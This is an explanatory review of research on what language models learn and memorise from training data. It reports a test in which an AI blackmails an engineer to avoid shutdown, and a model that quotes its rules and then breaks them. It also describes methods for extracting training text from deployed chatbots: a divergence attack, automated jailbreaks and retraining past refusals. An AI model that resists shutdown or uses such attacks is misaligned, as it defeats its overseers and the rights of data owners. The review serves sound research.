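Filtering works well for biology but poorly for toxicity. O'Brien and colleagues suggest this is because scientific knowledge is precise and comes from a small part of the corpus, so removing that part removes the knowledge. Insulting someone or trying to help with a crime takes no precise knowledge, and a model can learn to do either from almost any part of the corpus. They offer this explanation as speculation, but it fits the experiments so far.

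### Adding descriptions of AI behaviour

Web text includes a lot of fiction and commentary about AI, much of it about machines that turn on people. *Alignment Pretraining* tested whether models learn from such text how an AI is supposed to behave. The researchers pretrained four models with 6.9 billion weights each: one on an ordinary corpus, one with most discussion of AI removed, and two with about 1% synthetic documents added. In one set, AI systems faced temptations and behaved well, and in the other they behaved badly. The test questions offered a choice between an acceptable and an unacceptable action.

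As a base model, the ordinary model chose the unacceptable action 45% of the time. The rate was 31% for the model trained without AI discussion, 51% for the one trained with bad examples and 9% for the one trained with good examples. All four then went through the same fine-tuning and preference training. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the ordinary model then chose the unacceptable action 34% of the time, and the model trained with good examples still chose it 9% of the time. The model trained with bad examples now had a lower rate than the ordinary model, much as the 4chan models had.

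A model that chose at random would score 50%, so the ordinary base model's 45% is weak evidence that models learn to misbehave from the web. The good examples clearly had an effect, but the researchers had written thousands of documents for each main test question. The base model's rate still fell from 40% to 6% on other questions, for which they wrote none. The later training was also a weak comparison, because its safety examples mostly concerned misuse by people, which is a different problem from the one tested.

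OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) describes an attempt to repeat this with a larger model, about the size of o4-mini, that was then trained in mathematical reasoning and coding. On the same kind of multiple-choice question, the good examples still improved results and the bad ones still worsened them, though both effects were smaller. In more realistic conversations, the two sets of documents mostly gave similar results, at least as good as those with no added documents. When the models worked as agents, the average scores did not differ significantly. One possible reason is that both sets make AI misbehaviour more salient to the model, which could help it learn good behaviour later.

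Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) had more success at Anthropic, as described in *Teaching Claude Why*. They trained a model on documents about Claude's constitution, which is Anthropic's statement of the values it wants Claude to have, and on stories about AI systems that behave admirably. This training cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19% in a fictional scenario where an AI can blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. The benefits of training on such documents lasted through reinforcement learning. However, that reinforcement learning rewarded harmless behaviour, while OpenAI's included no safety training, which may partly explain why the two companies got different results. Anthropic also found that training on documents about a model's intended behaviour first made later fine-tuning more effective at every size tested, from 1,250 to 80,000 examples.

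Kutasov and colleagues think the blackmail arose because earlier safety training consisted mostly of conversations and didn't cover AI agents. They argue that the model, in an unfamiliar situation, treated the prompt as the start of a dramatic story and continued it as such stories usually go. Consistent with this, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more in a related scenario when the AI in it wasn't named Claude. If they are right, a safety-tuned model can fall back on patterns from its corpus without a jailbreak, at least in situations its later training didn't cover. The scenarios were built to tempt the model, though, so these rates are weak evidence of how it behaves in everyday use.

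### Information, behaviour and how easily a behaviour returns

Changing the corpus also lets researchers measure separately what a model knows, how it behaves and how easily a suppressed behaviour returns.

Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, produced a model whose behaviour did not match its knowledge. They invented a world in which AI clerks assign crews to trading voyages, and trained a model with 110 billion weights on 190 million tokens about clerks who follow a charter of fair rules. They then fine-tuned it on 8,192 assignments in which the charter's choice was also the most profitable. When the charter and profit later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. Changing 164 of the fine-tuning examples to favour profit over the charter cut this to 13%.

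The second model could still state the charter's rules, and in conversation it endorsed them about as often as the first. In a version of the experiment that used reinforcement learning, another model sometimes quoted the charter word for word in its reasoning and then chose the cheaper crew anyway. Getting these models to recite the charter would therefore reveal some of what was in their training text, but very little about how they assign crews.

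*Beyond Safe Data* measured how easily suppressed behaviour returns. The researchers split the pretraining text into passages of up to about 100 words and followed each with a verdict on whether it was safe. They used the same format in fine-tuning, so the 1.7-billion-parameter model learned to judge its own answers as it wrote them. They then retrained it on harmful examples mixed with a few dozen of the original fine-tuning examples, and made each answer start with a verdict. The model complied with 7% of harmful requests, compared with more than 75% for an ordinary safety-tuned model retrained on a similar mixture.

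Without those two precautions, which nobody can impose on people who download the weights, the figure rose from 7% to 79.5%. The model's habit of judging its own text lasted longer under hostile retraining when the model had learned it in pretraining as well as in fine-tuning. But retraining could still remove that habit much more easily than it could teach O'Brien and colleagues' models the biology they lacked.

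It is uncertain how much of this applies to the largest models. Rathi and Radford found that filtering became more effective as models grew, but their largest model was still very small by current standards. Li and colleagues say developers would have to experiment to find the best share of toxic text for their own models. Baines and colleagues used a much larger model, but they added documents to an existing base model and mostly ran each condition once. When OpenAI tried to scale up the documents about AI behaviour, an effect that was large in a model with 6.9 billion weights mostly disappeared in realistic tests of a bigger model.

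## Experiments that extract training text from deployed models

Outsiders can't run pretraining experiments like these on ChatGPT or Claude, because the companies don't release the training corpora or base models. They can still attempt extraction, which means trying to get a deployed model to output text and then checking where that text came from. Researchers have extracted thousands of web passages from ChatGPT and nearly complete novels from Claude, so safety-tuned models retain some of their training text word for word.

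### Recovering text with and without its opening

The simplest test is a prefix attack, in which a researcher gives a model the start of a training document and checks whether the model continues it word for word. This requires a copy of the document, so it is more useful for measuring memorisation than for stealing text. An attacker without a copy has to use unrelated prompts and then recognise training text in the model's output. In *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023) call text "discoverably" memorised if the first method recovers it and "extractably" memorised if the second does.

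Researchers compared prefix attacks with random prompts on GPT-Neo 6B, an open model with a public corpus, using about 16,600 passages that earlier researchers had tested. Prefix attacks recovered 5,010 passages, and random prompts recovered 2,417, but only after the model had generated several hundred billion tokens. The random prompts found just over a third of the passages that prefix attacks found, plus 618 that prefix attacks missed. The 16,600 test passages can't be a random sample of the corpus, since prefix attacks recovered 30% of them and usually recover about 1% of a corpus.

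Earlier researchers had verified only 600 passages that GPT-2 reproduced from its training data, about 0.00001% of that data. They checked each suspicious output by searching Google by hand. The models had reproduced far more training text than anyone had confirmed, and Nasr and colleagues found that the slow checking was the main reason for the low figure.

To automate the checking, Nasr and colleagues merged four public training collections into a nine-terabyte corpus and indexed it for exact searches. To set their 50-token rule, they compared the corpus with news articles written after the collections were made. Apart from direct quotations, they found no overlap longer than 25 tokens, and they doubled that length to rule out coincidence.

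The counts are probably too low, because the companies keep their actual corpora secret and the merged corpus covers only part of the web. When the researchers searched the web by hand for 494 of ChatGPT's outputs, they found 150, while the automatic search had found 70.

### Derailing ChatGPT

The researchers first gave each model random five-token snippets from Wikipedia and measured how much of its output matched the corpus. For open models, the share of copied tokens ranged from 0.03% to 1.4%. For gpt-3.5-turbo, the safety-tuned model then used in ChatGPT, it was 0.02% of 50 million tokens. The rate for gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, a related model that OpenAI had tuned to follow instructions but not to chat, was about 40 times higher, at 0.85%.

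The chat format alone could produce much of the difference, which therefore does not show that safety fine-tuning removed most of the memorised text. The format presents the snippet as a message from a user, so the model replies to it instead of continuing it. In one example, ChatGPT repeated the snippet and then asked how it could help.

Nasr and colleagues then found a way to make ChatGPT stop replying like an assistant. They gave it a monotonous task, which it performed for a while before producing unrelated text. Much of this text was nonsense, but some was copied from the web. The rate of copying rose about 150-fold, to roughly 3% of tokens, which was three times the sibling model's rate.

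The 2023 paper reports that the attack extracted more than 10,000 different passages of training text for $200. The 2025 version by Nasr and colleagues gives 27,171 in its results but still gives the older figure in its introduction, and neither version explains the change. The figures are compatible because the smaller one is only a lower limit. However, any such count depends on how the researchers treat near-duplicates, and even the 100 longest passages include four copies of one text about a silent-film actor. "More than 10,000" is therefore the safer figure to quote.

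The reproduced text included code, bibliographies, legal boilerplate, a complete copy of Poe's "The Raven" and the contact details of dozens of people. The longest passage, from a website's terms of service, was more than 4,000 characters long. ChatGPT produced 93% of the passages only once, so it wasn't just repeating a few of them.

The wording of the attack affected the kind and amount of text the model produced. Prompts that mentioned books or poems produced literature, and obscene prompts were more likely to produce pornography. Some words in the prompts yielded over 100 times as much recited text as others.

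Nasr and colleagues next ran a prefix attack on the 1,000 longest passages they had extracted. Given all but the last 50 tokens of each passage, ChatGPT completed only 3.5% of them exactly, although it had output all of them under the other attack. Its sibling model completed 75%. An auditor who tried only natural prompts would have concluded that ChatGPT had memorised very little.

Both models had memorised the same passages, even though OpenAI had probably fine-tuned the two models on different data, so they most likely learned the passages in pretraining.

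### Other models, and what OpenAI patched

The attack did not work on GPT-4. The open models that Nasr and colleagues tested also strayed from the task, but they almost never recited training text. LLaMA 65B, the largest of them, did so in less than 0.14% of cases.

Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro abandoned the task in 44% of 3,750 attempts, but only 0.35% of the tokens it then wrote were copied. The attack recovered text from 23 documents and cost $113, or nearly $5 per document, compared with at most two cents per passage for ChatGPT. In *Retracing the Past*, Ko, Billa and colleagues (2025) also found this kind of attack unreliable. In their tests on open models, recited text followed a sustained period in which the model's next-token predictions were very uncertain.

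Nasr and colleagues discovered the attack in July 2023, told OpenAI on 30 August and waited 90 days before publishing. The attack no longer worked by the time of the 2025 version of their paper, but blocking a prompt doesn't remove anything from the weights. The researchers thought their other method, retraining, would be harder to block without major changes to commercial fine-tuning services.

### Retraining a chat model to continue text

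The retraining experiments used 1,000 examples in which the user's message was the first few tokens of a text and the model's reply was the whole text. One set of examples came from ordinary documents in a public corpus, and the other from passages that ChatGPT had already recited. Retraining cost $3 for GPT-3.5 and $30 for GPT-4. The researchers then prompted the models with 1,000 random Wikipedia snippets and excluded any text that was in the retraining data.

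The table shows the share of generated tokens that belonged to copied passages. The last column gives the rate for GPT-3.5's sibling model without chat tuning and for Llama 2's actual base model.

| Model | Before retraining | Retrained on ordinary documents | Retrained on recited passages | Sibling or base model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.08% | 4.27% | 16.87% | 2.48% |
| GPT-4 | 0.60% | 4.80% | 11.35% | not tested |
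| Llama 2 70B | 0.00% | 0.12% | 1.44% | 4.11% |

Retraining clearly made memorised text easier to extract, but judging by these figures, it doesn't seem to have restored the base model. Retrained Llama 2 recited memorised text at no more than about a third of its base model's rate, though Nasr and colleagues suggest that a stronger attack might recover more. After retraining on recited passages, GPT-3.5 recited nearly seven times as much as its sibling model. A thousand examples of recitation seem to have taught it to recite, just as ten harmful examples taught GPT-3.5 to comply with harmful requests.

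The researchers also used a slightly different version of the method to target particular documents. They gave retrained GPT-3.5 models the opening of a document and checked whether the next 50 tokens matched the original exactly. They did for more than 75% of the passages already known to be memorised, but for only about 4% of excerpts from published books. With GPT-4, about 6% of the book excerpts matched.

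A retrained GPT-4 also continued many of the *New York Times* articles named in the newspaper's lawsuit against OpenAI. It did worse on randomly chosen articles from the same period, so testing only the lawsuit's articles would have overestimated how much of the newspaper GPT-4 could reproduce.

### Books in open-weight models

Averages such as 4% can hide large differences between books. In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025) measured extraction separately for each book. They tested 14 models on 200 books from Books3, a pirated collection of nearly 200,000 books that several developers are known to have trained on. The models continue text and have no chat tuning.

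The researchers cut each book into overlapping passages of 100 tokens, starting a new one every ten characters. They gave the model the first 50 tokens and calculated the probability p that it would produce the next 50 exactly, by multiplying the probabilities of the individual tokens. They read these probabilities directly from the model instead of generating thousands of answers and counting the matches. A passage counted as extracted if p was at least 0.1%, or about one success in 1,000 attempts.

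To reach the 0.1% threshold, the 50 correct tokens (words or word fragments) need a geometric average probability of about 87%. If the model gave each one a probability of 90%, the whole continuation would have a probability of 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. Language models rarely assign such high probabilities to 50 tokens in a row unless they have memorised them.

By this measure, most of the models had not memorised most of the books, even in part. But Llama 3.1 70B had memorised a few almost completely, including *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* and Orwell's *1984*. Given only the first few words of the first chapter, and with no randomness in the choice of tokens, it produced a nearly exact copy of the whole Harry Potter book.

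If a model had memorised two of 200 equally long books completely and nothing of the rest, its average memorisation would be 1%, which is wrong for every book. Cooper and colleagues make a similar point about lawsuits, where courts usually need to know about a specific work. The average also can't settle whether the model resembles its corpus, because it doesn't distinguish slight memorisation of the whole corpus from perfect recall of a very small part. The second description is much closer for these models and books.

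### Thirteen books and four commercial models

Commercial chat models have refusals and filters, and outsiders can't see their probabilities. Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, tested whether long passages could still be extracted. In August and September 2025, they tried to extract thirteen books from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3. Eleven of the books were under copyright in the United States. The researchers chose most of the books because Llama 3.1 70B had memorised them heavily.

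In the first phase, the researchers gave the model a sentence or two from the start of the book, with part of the text missing, and asked it to continue. An attempt succeeded if the reply contained an unbroken run of words covering at least 60% of the missing part. Gemini and Grok complied with the plain request. Claude and GPT-4.1 refused, so the researchers used an automated jailbreak that made up to 10,000 attempts, varying the request at random.

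If this worked, the second phase consisted of asking the model to continue, again and again, until it refused, announced the end of the book or used up the budget. The researchers supplied no more of the book. They then measured near-verbatim recall:

near-verbatim recall = m / |B|

Here |B| is the number of words in the book, and m is the number of words the model reproduced in long, almost exact passages, in the right order. To calculate m, a program finds exact matches, joins those separated by no more than two words, and drops anything shorter than 20 words. It then joins the remaining pieces across gaps of up to ten words and keeps only passages with at least 100 matching words. Words in the gaps don't count towards m.

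This measure does not count chance similarities or paraphrases. GPT-4.1, for example, continued *A Game of Thrones* with the right characters and much the same events but scored about zero, because almost none of the wording matched.

The table gives the results for the first Harry Potter book, with recall for the fourth book in the last column. The costs are for the second phase only.

| Model | Jailbreak attempts | Recall, first book | Longest passage | Cost | Recall, fourth book |
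|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 258 | 95.8% | 6,658 words | $119.97 | 35.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | none | 76.8% | 9,070 words | $2.44 | 0.0% |
| Grok 3 | none | 70.3% | 6,337 words | $8.16 | 0.1% |
| GPT-4.1 | 5,179 | 4.0% | 821 words | $1.37 | 0.1% |

The paper's appendix gives slightly lower recall for the first book (92.3%, 74.0%, 69.0% and 3.9%), but the differences are too small to matter here.

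Claude also reproduced *1984*, *Frankenstein* and *The Great Gatsby* almost completely. Such results were unusual, even though the researchers had mostly picked books they expected to be able to extract. Of the 45 runs in the appendix, 34 recovered 10% of the book or less, and eight of the other 11 were runs on Claude. Even Claude reproduced only 0.1% of *Catch-22* and 2% of *Beloved*.

A low percentage of a long book can still be a lot of text. The 4.0% extracted from GPT-4.1 came to about 3,200 words, which would matter to a copyright holder.

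As a control, Ahmed and colleagues used *The Society of Unknowable Objects*, a novel published on 31 July 2025, after all four models' training data ended. The first phase failed with every model, as expected if the method depends on memorisation. It also failed with all four models on *The Duchess War*, a romance from 2012. A single control gives little basis for estimating how often long matches occur without memorisation, and this one has no recall score because it never reached the second phase. However, the strongest results hardly need a control, because a model would not reproduce thousands of words of an existing novel by chance.

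### Why the percentages don't rank the models

Ahmed and colleagues warn against concluding from these results that Claude memorised the most and GPT-4.1 the least. They chose different settings for each model to extract as much text as possible, and mostly report the best single run. They tuned Gemini's settings on the first Harry Potter book, so its 76.8% is a best case, and other settings gave quite different results.

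GPT-4.1 scored only 4.0% mainly because it refused to continue. It stopped at the end of the first chapter of Harry Potter, and everything after that counted as not recovered. The researchers recovered more text when they started afresh at each chapter and retried after refusals. The same request could fail several times and then succeed after a delay. This method gave GPT-4.1 the opening sentence of every chapter, so the result isn't a fair comparison with the other models either, but it shows that GPT-4.1 had memorised more than its original score indicates.

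Limits on requests also affected the scores. The fourth Harry Potter book has about 198,000 words, but Claude wrote only about 97,000 before reaching the limit, so it could not have scored 50%. Of the words it wrote, 73% counted as recited.

The amount of text recalled this way is a lower limit on what the weights hold, because it depends on refusals, filters, settings and the researchers' patience as well as on memorisation. These limits matter less for the question of whether safety fine-tuning removes memorised books. It evidently had not removed them from Claude, and the researchers didn't need a jailbreak for Gemini and Grok, which may also matter in court.

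Newer products have since replaced all four. The researchers notified the companies on 9 September 2025. By late November, Claude 3.7 Sonnet was no longer available in Anthropic's chat application, but the method still worked on some of the systems in December. Companies change models and filters often, so readers can't assume the percentages apply to the products of late 2026.

### Extracting data from later training

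Models can recite text from the later stages of training as well as from pretraining. In *Extracting alignment data in open models*, Barbero, Gu and colleagues (2025) extracted examples from these later stages, including instruction tuning and reinforcement learning. Chat models learn in these stages to recognise special markers that separate the user's messages from the model's. The researchers gave open models only the markers that normally come before a user's message and let them continue. The models often produced a question and an answer much like those in their later training.

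The main experiment used OLMo 2 13B, whose developers have published its training data. The researchers found almost no close matches in wording between the model's output and this data. They then used a second model to turn each text into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and found at least ten times as much apparent memorisation when they compared these lists. In one case, OLMo reproduced an arithmetic problem and its solution but changed some of the multiple-choice options. The two versions scored 0.70 for similarity in wording, well below the usual threshold of 0.9, and 0.99 for similarity in meaning.

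Matches in meaning are weaker evidence than 50 identical tokens, however, because two people could independently write very similar arithmetic problems. The background level of similarity was also high. Texts that OLMo 2 generated without the user marker had an average similarity score of 0.857 against their nearest training example, compared with 0.892 for texts generated with it. Barbero and colleagues set their threshold at 0.95 after reviewing examples by hand.

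Open-Reasoner-Zero, a model trained by reinforcement learning on mathematics problems, reproduced some of those problems word for word. This surprised the researchers, because reinforcement learning rewards correct answers and doesn't directly train a model to predict the questions.

The researchers also trained a new model on about 930,000 examples generated by OLMo 2. On most tests, it did about as well as a model trained on the original data, but it was clearly worse at following precise instructions. So the extracted examples kept much of what made the originals useful, even where the wording differed.

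The method needs control over the markers, which providers of closed models normally don't allow, so it doesn't apply directly to products like ChatGPT. Given an empty conversation, the open models tended to write questions and answers like those used to train them as assistants. This complicates the idea that a chat model with nothing to answer produces text like that found on the web.

### Why a recited novel isn't a typical sample of the corpus

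Claude reproduced nearly all of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*, which shows that its weights hold that book. But as with other attacks, the researchers chose the input to get a particular result. They started with books that another model had memorised, prompted Claude with the opening of each and kept the best run, so the result can't be used to estimate how much of the corpus Claude could recite.

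Memorisation is selective even before a researcher chooses anything. Nasr and colleagues note that models are much more likely to recite text that occurs many times in their training data, and a famous book will often be there in several copies and many quotations. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a corpus contains a million documents that occur once each and ten famous ones that occur 1,000 times each. Suppose also that a model can recite each document that occurs once with probability 1 in 100,000 and each famous one with probability 0.9. On average, it would be able to recite ten of the documents that occur once and nine of the famous ones. The famous documents would then make up 47% of the documents it can recite but only about 1% of the corpus, even counting every copy.

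Attacks that don't target a particular document avoid some of this selection, so the passages from ChatGPT are better evidence about the corpus than the novels are. The passages show that the corpus contained code, poems, legal notices and personal details, but not in what proportions, because repeated text is easier to extract and the words in the prompt influenced the kind of text that followed.

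The amount of memorised text is also small. Nasr and colleagues extrapolated from GPT-Neo to estimate that ChatGPT had memorised about a gigabyte of text from their nine-terabyte matching corpus, and probably more. A gigabyte would fill more than a thousand novels, but it is only about one part in 9,000 of the corpus. ChatGPT could resemble the rest only in its opinions, style or variety, which a search for matching strings can't detect.

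## When recited text proves memorisation

A model can reproduce a passage from its training corpus without having memorised it, most plainly when the prompt supplies the passage and asks the model to repeat it. In *Extractable Memorization from First Principles*, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) asked OLMo 2 32B Instruct, whose training corpus is public, to repeat the openings of 3,000 Wikipedia entries from that corpus and 3,000 that appeared after its training data ended. The model repeated 70.1% of the first group and 70.6% of the second verbatim. Someone who tested only the first group could have reported a very high rate of extraction, even though the model was just copying from the prompt.

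Other tests have the same problem in a less obvious form. One published test counts a text as memorised if a computer search finds a shorter prompt that makes the model produce it. Using a slightly relaxed version on Llama 2 13B, Cooper and colleagues found such a prompt for a famous quotation from the ice hockey player Wayne Gretzky. They also found one for a remark the basketball player Jalen Brunson made in 2026, long after the model was trained, though that prompt contained several words of the remark. Llama may well have memorised Gretzky's line, but passing this test doesn't prove it.

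Shorter passages need such a check because a good model can predict some of them without having seen them. The novels that Claude recited almost in full hardly need one.

### Comparing seen text with unseen text

To show that a model has memorised a passage, a researcher has to show that the model gives it a higher probability than it gives to similar text it has never seen. Cooper and colleagues compare the passages under test, which they call candidates, with controls. The controls have the same length and format and come from the same kind of source, but the model can't have seen them. Both groups are scored by the same procedure, and a passage's score is usually the probability that the model produces it word for word when given the text that precedes it.

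With N controls, the p-value of a candidate is

p = (1 + number of controls that score at least as high as the candidate) / (N + 1)

Leaving ties aside, the p-value is the candidate's rank among all N + 1 scores, counted from the top, divided by N + 1. If the model had never seen the candidate, its score would be one more draw from the same distribution as the controls' scores, and every rank would be equally likely. The chance of a p-value of 5% or less would then be at most 5%. The researcher chooses this false-positive rate before looking at the scores and claims memorisation only if the p-value is no higher.

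With 99 controls and a false-positive rate of 5%, a candidate must score above the fifth-highest control. Suppose the fifth-highest control has a probability of 2%, the candidate has 6%, and two controls score higher than the candidate. The p-value is (1 + 2)/100 = 0.03, which supports a claim of memorisation. If six controls scored higher, the p-value would be 0.07, too high to support the claim. A candidate that scores above all 99 controls has a p-value of 0.01, the lowest possible, so a researcher who wants a false-positive rate of 0.1% needs at least 999 controls.

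The 5% rate is an average over possible sets of 99 controls, and any one set may contain unusually predictable or unpredictable passages. If the scores are independent and have no ties, the true rate is between about 2% and 10% for 95% of sets. The rate applies to each candidate separately, so a researcher who tested 1,000 unseen passages would expect about 50 false claims.

The method depends on controls that the model has never seen, even in slightly different form, and that otherwise resemble the candidates in everything that affects the score. The first condition often fails because new text quotes old text. A control that contains text the model has seen tends to score highly and raise the threshold, so the researcher misses some memorisation but makes no extra false claims. A poorly matched control can do more harm, because it can lead to false claims. If the controls were recent Wikipedia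 entries on subjects harder to predict than those of the candidates, for example, the threshold would be too low. Some texts have no good match. There are no new Sherlock Holmes stories by Arthur Conan Doyle, so a researcher would have to use a looser match, such as other unseen mysteries.

In the repetition experiment, the controls score as highly as the candidates, so the comparison gives no evidence of memorisation. The model may still have memorised some of the passages, and a different prompt might bring them out.

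### Ten tokens and fifty

Cooper and colleagues applied the comparison to the base version of OLMo 2 32B, using 5,000 Wikipedia passages from its training data and 5,000 from entries dated 2024, after that data ended. They gave the model 50 tokens from each passage, had it always choose the most probable next token, and checked whether the next 10 or the next 50 tokens matched the original text exactly.

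The model reproduced 7.54% of the seen 10-token passages. The false-positive rate, estimated from the unseen passages, was 1.84%. Ordinary predictability could therefore explain about a quarter of the matches on seen passages, though the comparison can't show which ones. A study without controls would have counted every match as memorisation. With 50 tokens, the rates were 0.74% for seen passages and 0.04% for unseen ones. The 0.04% came from a single control passage, which turned out to contain text from the training corpus.

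When both tests used the same false-positive rate of about 0.1%, Cooper and colleagues found that the model had memorised 2.64% of the 50-token passages and 1.06% of the 10-token ones, after subtracting the false positives. The raw rates gave the opposite order, with ten times as many short passages counted as memorised as long ones. At the matched rate, a 10-token passage counted as memorised only if the model gave it a probability above 95%, because the model gave a few unseen passages probabilities nearly that high. A 50-token passage needed a probability of only about 1 in 112,000.

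These results support the 50-token minimum that Nasr and colleagues used in their work on ChatGPT. Some researchers have argued that even exact matches are poor evidence of memorisation, because models can complete text they were not explicitly trained on. Cooper and colleagues reply that this research did not account for near-copies of the supposedly unseen text in the training data. They add that when a test fails to separate seen from unseen text, the failure shows only that this particular test is unreliable.

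### Memorised but too improbable to extract

Cooper and colleagues compared each book with a later one by the same author, because a single book isn't a random sample from a population. They cut both into overlapping 50-token passages and calculated the probability of each passage under Llama 3.1 70B, whose training data included the older books. They removed the newer book's quotations from earlier works, such as the repeated ones from Poe's "The Raven" in *Sunrise on the Reaping*, then set the threshold at the highest probability left in that book. The table shows how much of each older book fell in passages above the threshold.

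| Older book | Newer book used as control | Share above threshold | Share above 100,000 times the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| *The Da Vinci Code* | *The Secret of Secrets* | 68.5% | 55.6% |
| *The Hunger Games* | *Sunrise on the Reaping* | 53.3% | 46.4% |
| *We Were Eight Years in Power* | *The Message* | 31.3% | 28.4% |

In a fourth book, Joseph Finder's thriller *Killer Instinct*, only one passage passed.

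The thresholds were extremely low, between 10⁻²⁷ and 10⁻²¹. A 50-token passage has a probability of 10⁻²¹ if the model gives its tokens a geometric average probability of about 38%. Any passage above the threshold was more probable than everything in the unseen book, but one with a probability near 10⁻²¹ could not be obtained in practice just by asking. An attacker would need about 3 × 10²¹ attempts for a 95% chance of seeing it once, which would take nearly seven times the age of the universe at a thousand attempts a second.

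Cooper and colleagues therefore propose calling a passage extractable only if it passes the matched comparison and an attacker could obtain it in a realistic number of attempts. With 100,000 attempts per passage, 12.3% of *The Da Vinci Code* was extractable word for word, or 18.7% if up to five tokens per passage could differ. By these measures, Llama has memorised more than half of the book in a way ordinary sampling would never reveal.

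These shares are less certain than the Wikipedia rates. Neighbouring passages overlap, so the p-value formula doesn't apply, and a threshold taken from one control book has no known false-positive rate. Llama may also have learned the older book's names and events from reviews and summaries, which would make its sentences easier to predict even where the model hadn't memorised the wording. However, most of the text above the threshold exceeded it by a factor of more than 100,000, so a moderate error in the threshold would not change the results much.

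### Retraining models to expand plot summaries

In March 2026, Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues made much larger claims about commercial models in *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*. They retrained three models (DeepSeek-V3.1, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro) to turn a summary of part of a book into full prose in the author's style. To make the summaries, they cut books into excerpts of 300 to 500 words and had GPT-4o summarise each excerpt in about half as many words, keeping the characters' names and the order of events. They then gave the retrained models summaries of a book that was not in the retraining data. These prompts contain only a description of the text, plus any original phrases that slip into the summary, whereas a prefix attack supplies part of the text itself.

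The researchers tested 81 books by 47 authors and collected 100 answers for every excerpt. For 30 of the books, they had retrained the models on other works by the same author. For the other 51, none of them by Haruki Murakami, they had retrained the models only on Murakami's novels. They measured coverage, the share of a book's words that belong to a run of five or more words also found in one of the answers. Before counting, they removed any five-word run already in the summary.

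Without retraining, GPT-4o averaged 7.4% coverage and never reproduced more than 26 words in a row. After retraining, the three models averaged 35.2% on books by the author they had trained on and 48.5% on books by other authors. The abstract reports coverage of up to 85–90% and single passages of more than 460 words. Google's output filter probably lowered some of Gemini's scores by blocking its answers.

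Liu and colleagues conclude that retraining gave the models access to text they had memorised in pretraining. The choice of author made almost no difference. Work by five randomly chosen authors gave nearly the same coverage as Murakami's, and so did Virginia Woolf's novels in a test on *The Handmaid's Tale*. Coverage of that book was much lower when they retrained the models on machine-written stories. They attribute the difference to pretraining, since the models had almost certainly seen Woolf's novels there but not the machine-written stories.

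They also tested Llama 3.1 405B, whose base and instruction-tuned weights are both public. The base model's coverage reached 92.0%, with continuous blocks of up to 2,680 words. Instruction tuning reduced coverage to between 10.5% and 24.5%, depending on the book, and retraining on Murakami raised it to between 49.7% and 80.3%. Two French novels followed the same pattern, although the retraining used only English text. As with ChatGPT, later training had made memorised text harder to extract without removing it.

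### The objection to five-word matches

Cooper, who led the work on matched comparisons, disputes the coverage figures in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* (2026). The paper argues that runs of five words are far too short to show memorisation, for which the usual minimum is 50 tokens, or about 37 words. Coverage also pools matches from many answers. A book with 300 excerpts produces 30,000 answers, totalling about 100 times the length of the book, and one chance match is enough to mark a phrase as covered everywhere it occurs in the book. In 24 of the 243 combinations of book and model, coverage was between 20% and 51% even though no answer reproduced more than 20 consecutive words of its excerpt.

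The summaries could also leak the text. Cooper imagines a summary that mentions a hobbit named Frodo, his companion Sam and a decision to go down to the marsh. A capable model might well write "Frodo and Sam went down to the marsh", and those might be the exact words of the book. The match would count as memorisation because the summary contains no run of five words from that sentence. The released code makes this more likely for GPT-4o, because it includes an instruction to use every sentence of the summary in order.

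Liu and colleagues could have measured both problems by running the whole procedure on comparable books published after the models were trained. Any coverage of those books would have been a false positive. The test with machine-written stories can't replace this comparison, because it changed the retraining data but kept the same test book. A model retrained on real novels might also get better at producing a novelist's wording, whether or not it had memorised the book.

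Even with the machine-written stories, GPT-4o's coverage of *The Handmaid's Tale* was 19.4%, and Gemini's was 28.2%. Cooper objects that the paper called this "near-zero extraction" while treating similar percentages elsewhere as memorisation. GPT-4o's longest run in this test was only 18 words, but Gemini produced one of 64 words and DeepSeek one of 90. Some of Gemini's and DeepSeek's coverage was probably real memorisation, so these figures aren't a reliable estimate of false positives either.

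Cooper also criticises the paper for not reporting what the experiments cost. He estimates that running GPT-4o alone cost $11,500 to $14,400, or roughly $140 to $180 per book. For that money, an attacker would get scattered fragments mixed with invented text, and would need a copy of the book to write the summaries and put the fragments in order. This matters for lawsuits where authors argue that a model's output could replace their books.

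Cooper accepts that the passages of hundreds of words are genuine extraction. He also thinks it very plausible that retraining could reveal huge amounts of memorised text in leading models. But he disputes that these experiments show a model has memorised most of a book.

### How much of the book-retraining result survives

A later version of *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* adds the breakdown by length that Cooper had found missing. In the tests on authors outside the retraining data, 76.6% of the covered words were in runs of five to nine words, and 5.6% were in runs of at least 50. In the same-author tests, the shares were 89.8% and 1.7%. The table compares coverage at the two lengths for the books with the most long runs. Its last two rows are estimates, calculated by multiplying average coverage by the share from long runs.

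| Book | Model | Coverage by runs of 5+ words | Coverage by runs of 50+ words |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Coraline* | GPT-4o | 91.9% | 68.9% |
| *The Hunger Games* | GPT-4o | 79.2% | 43.6% |
| *Twilight* | GPT-4o | 85.9% | 43.6% |
| *Sapiens* | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 85.1% | 41.6% |
| *Sapiens* | GPT-4o | 68.1% | 24.1% |
| Average of 51 books by other authors | all three | 48.5% | about 2.7% |
| Average of 30 books by the same author | all three | 35.2% | about 0.6% |

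The claim of extensive memorisation holds up well for a few very popular books. For most of the others, nearly all the coverage comes from short runs. Similar percentages can also have very different causes. GPT-4o covered 41% of *Eat Pray Love*, with 152 separate runs of more than 20 words, the longest of them 171 words. It covered 43% of *The Love Hypothesis*, but its longest run was 17 words.

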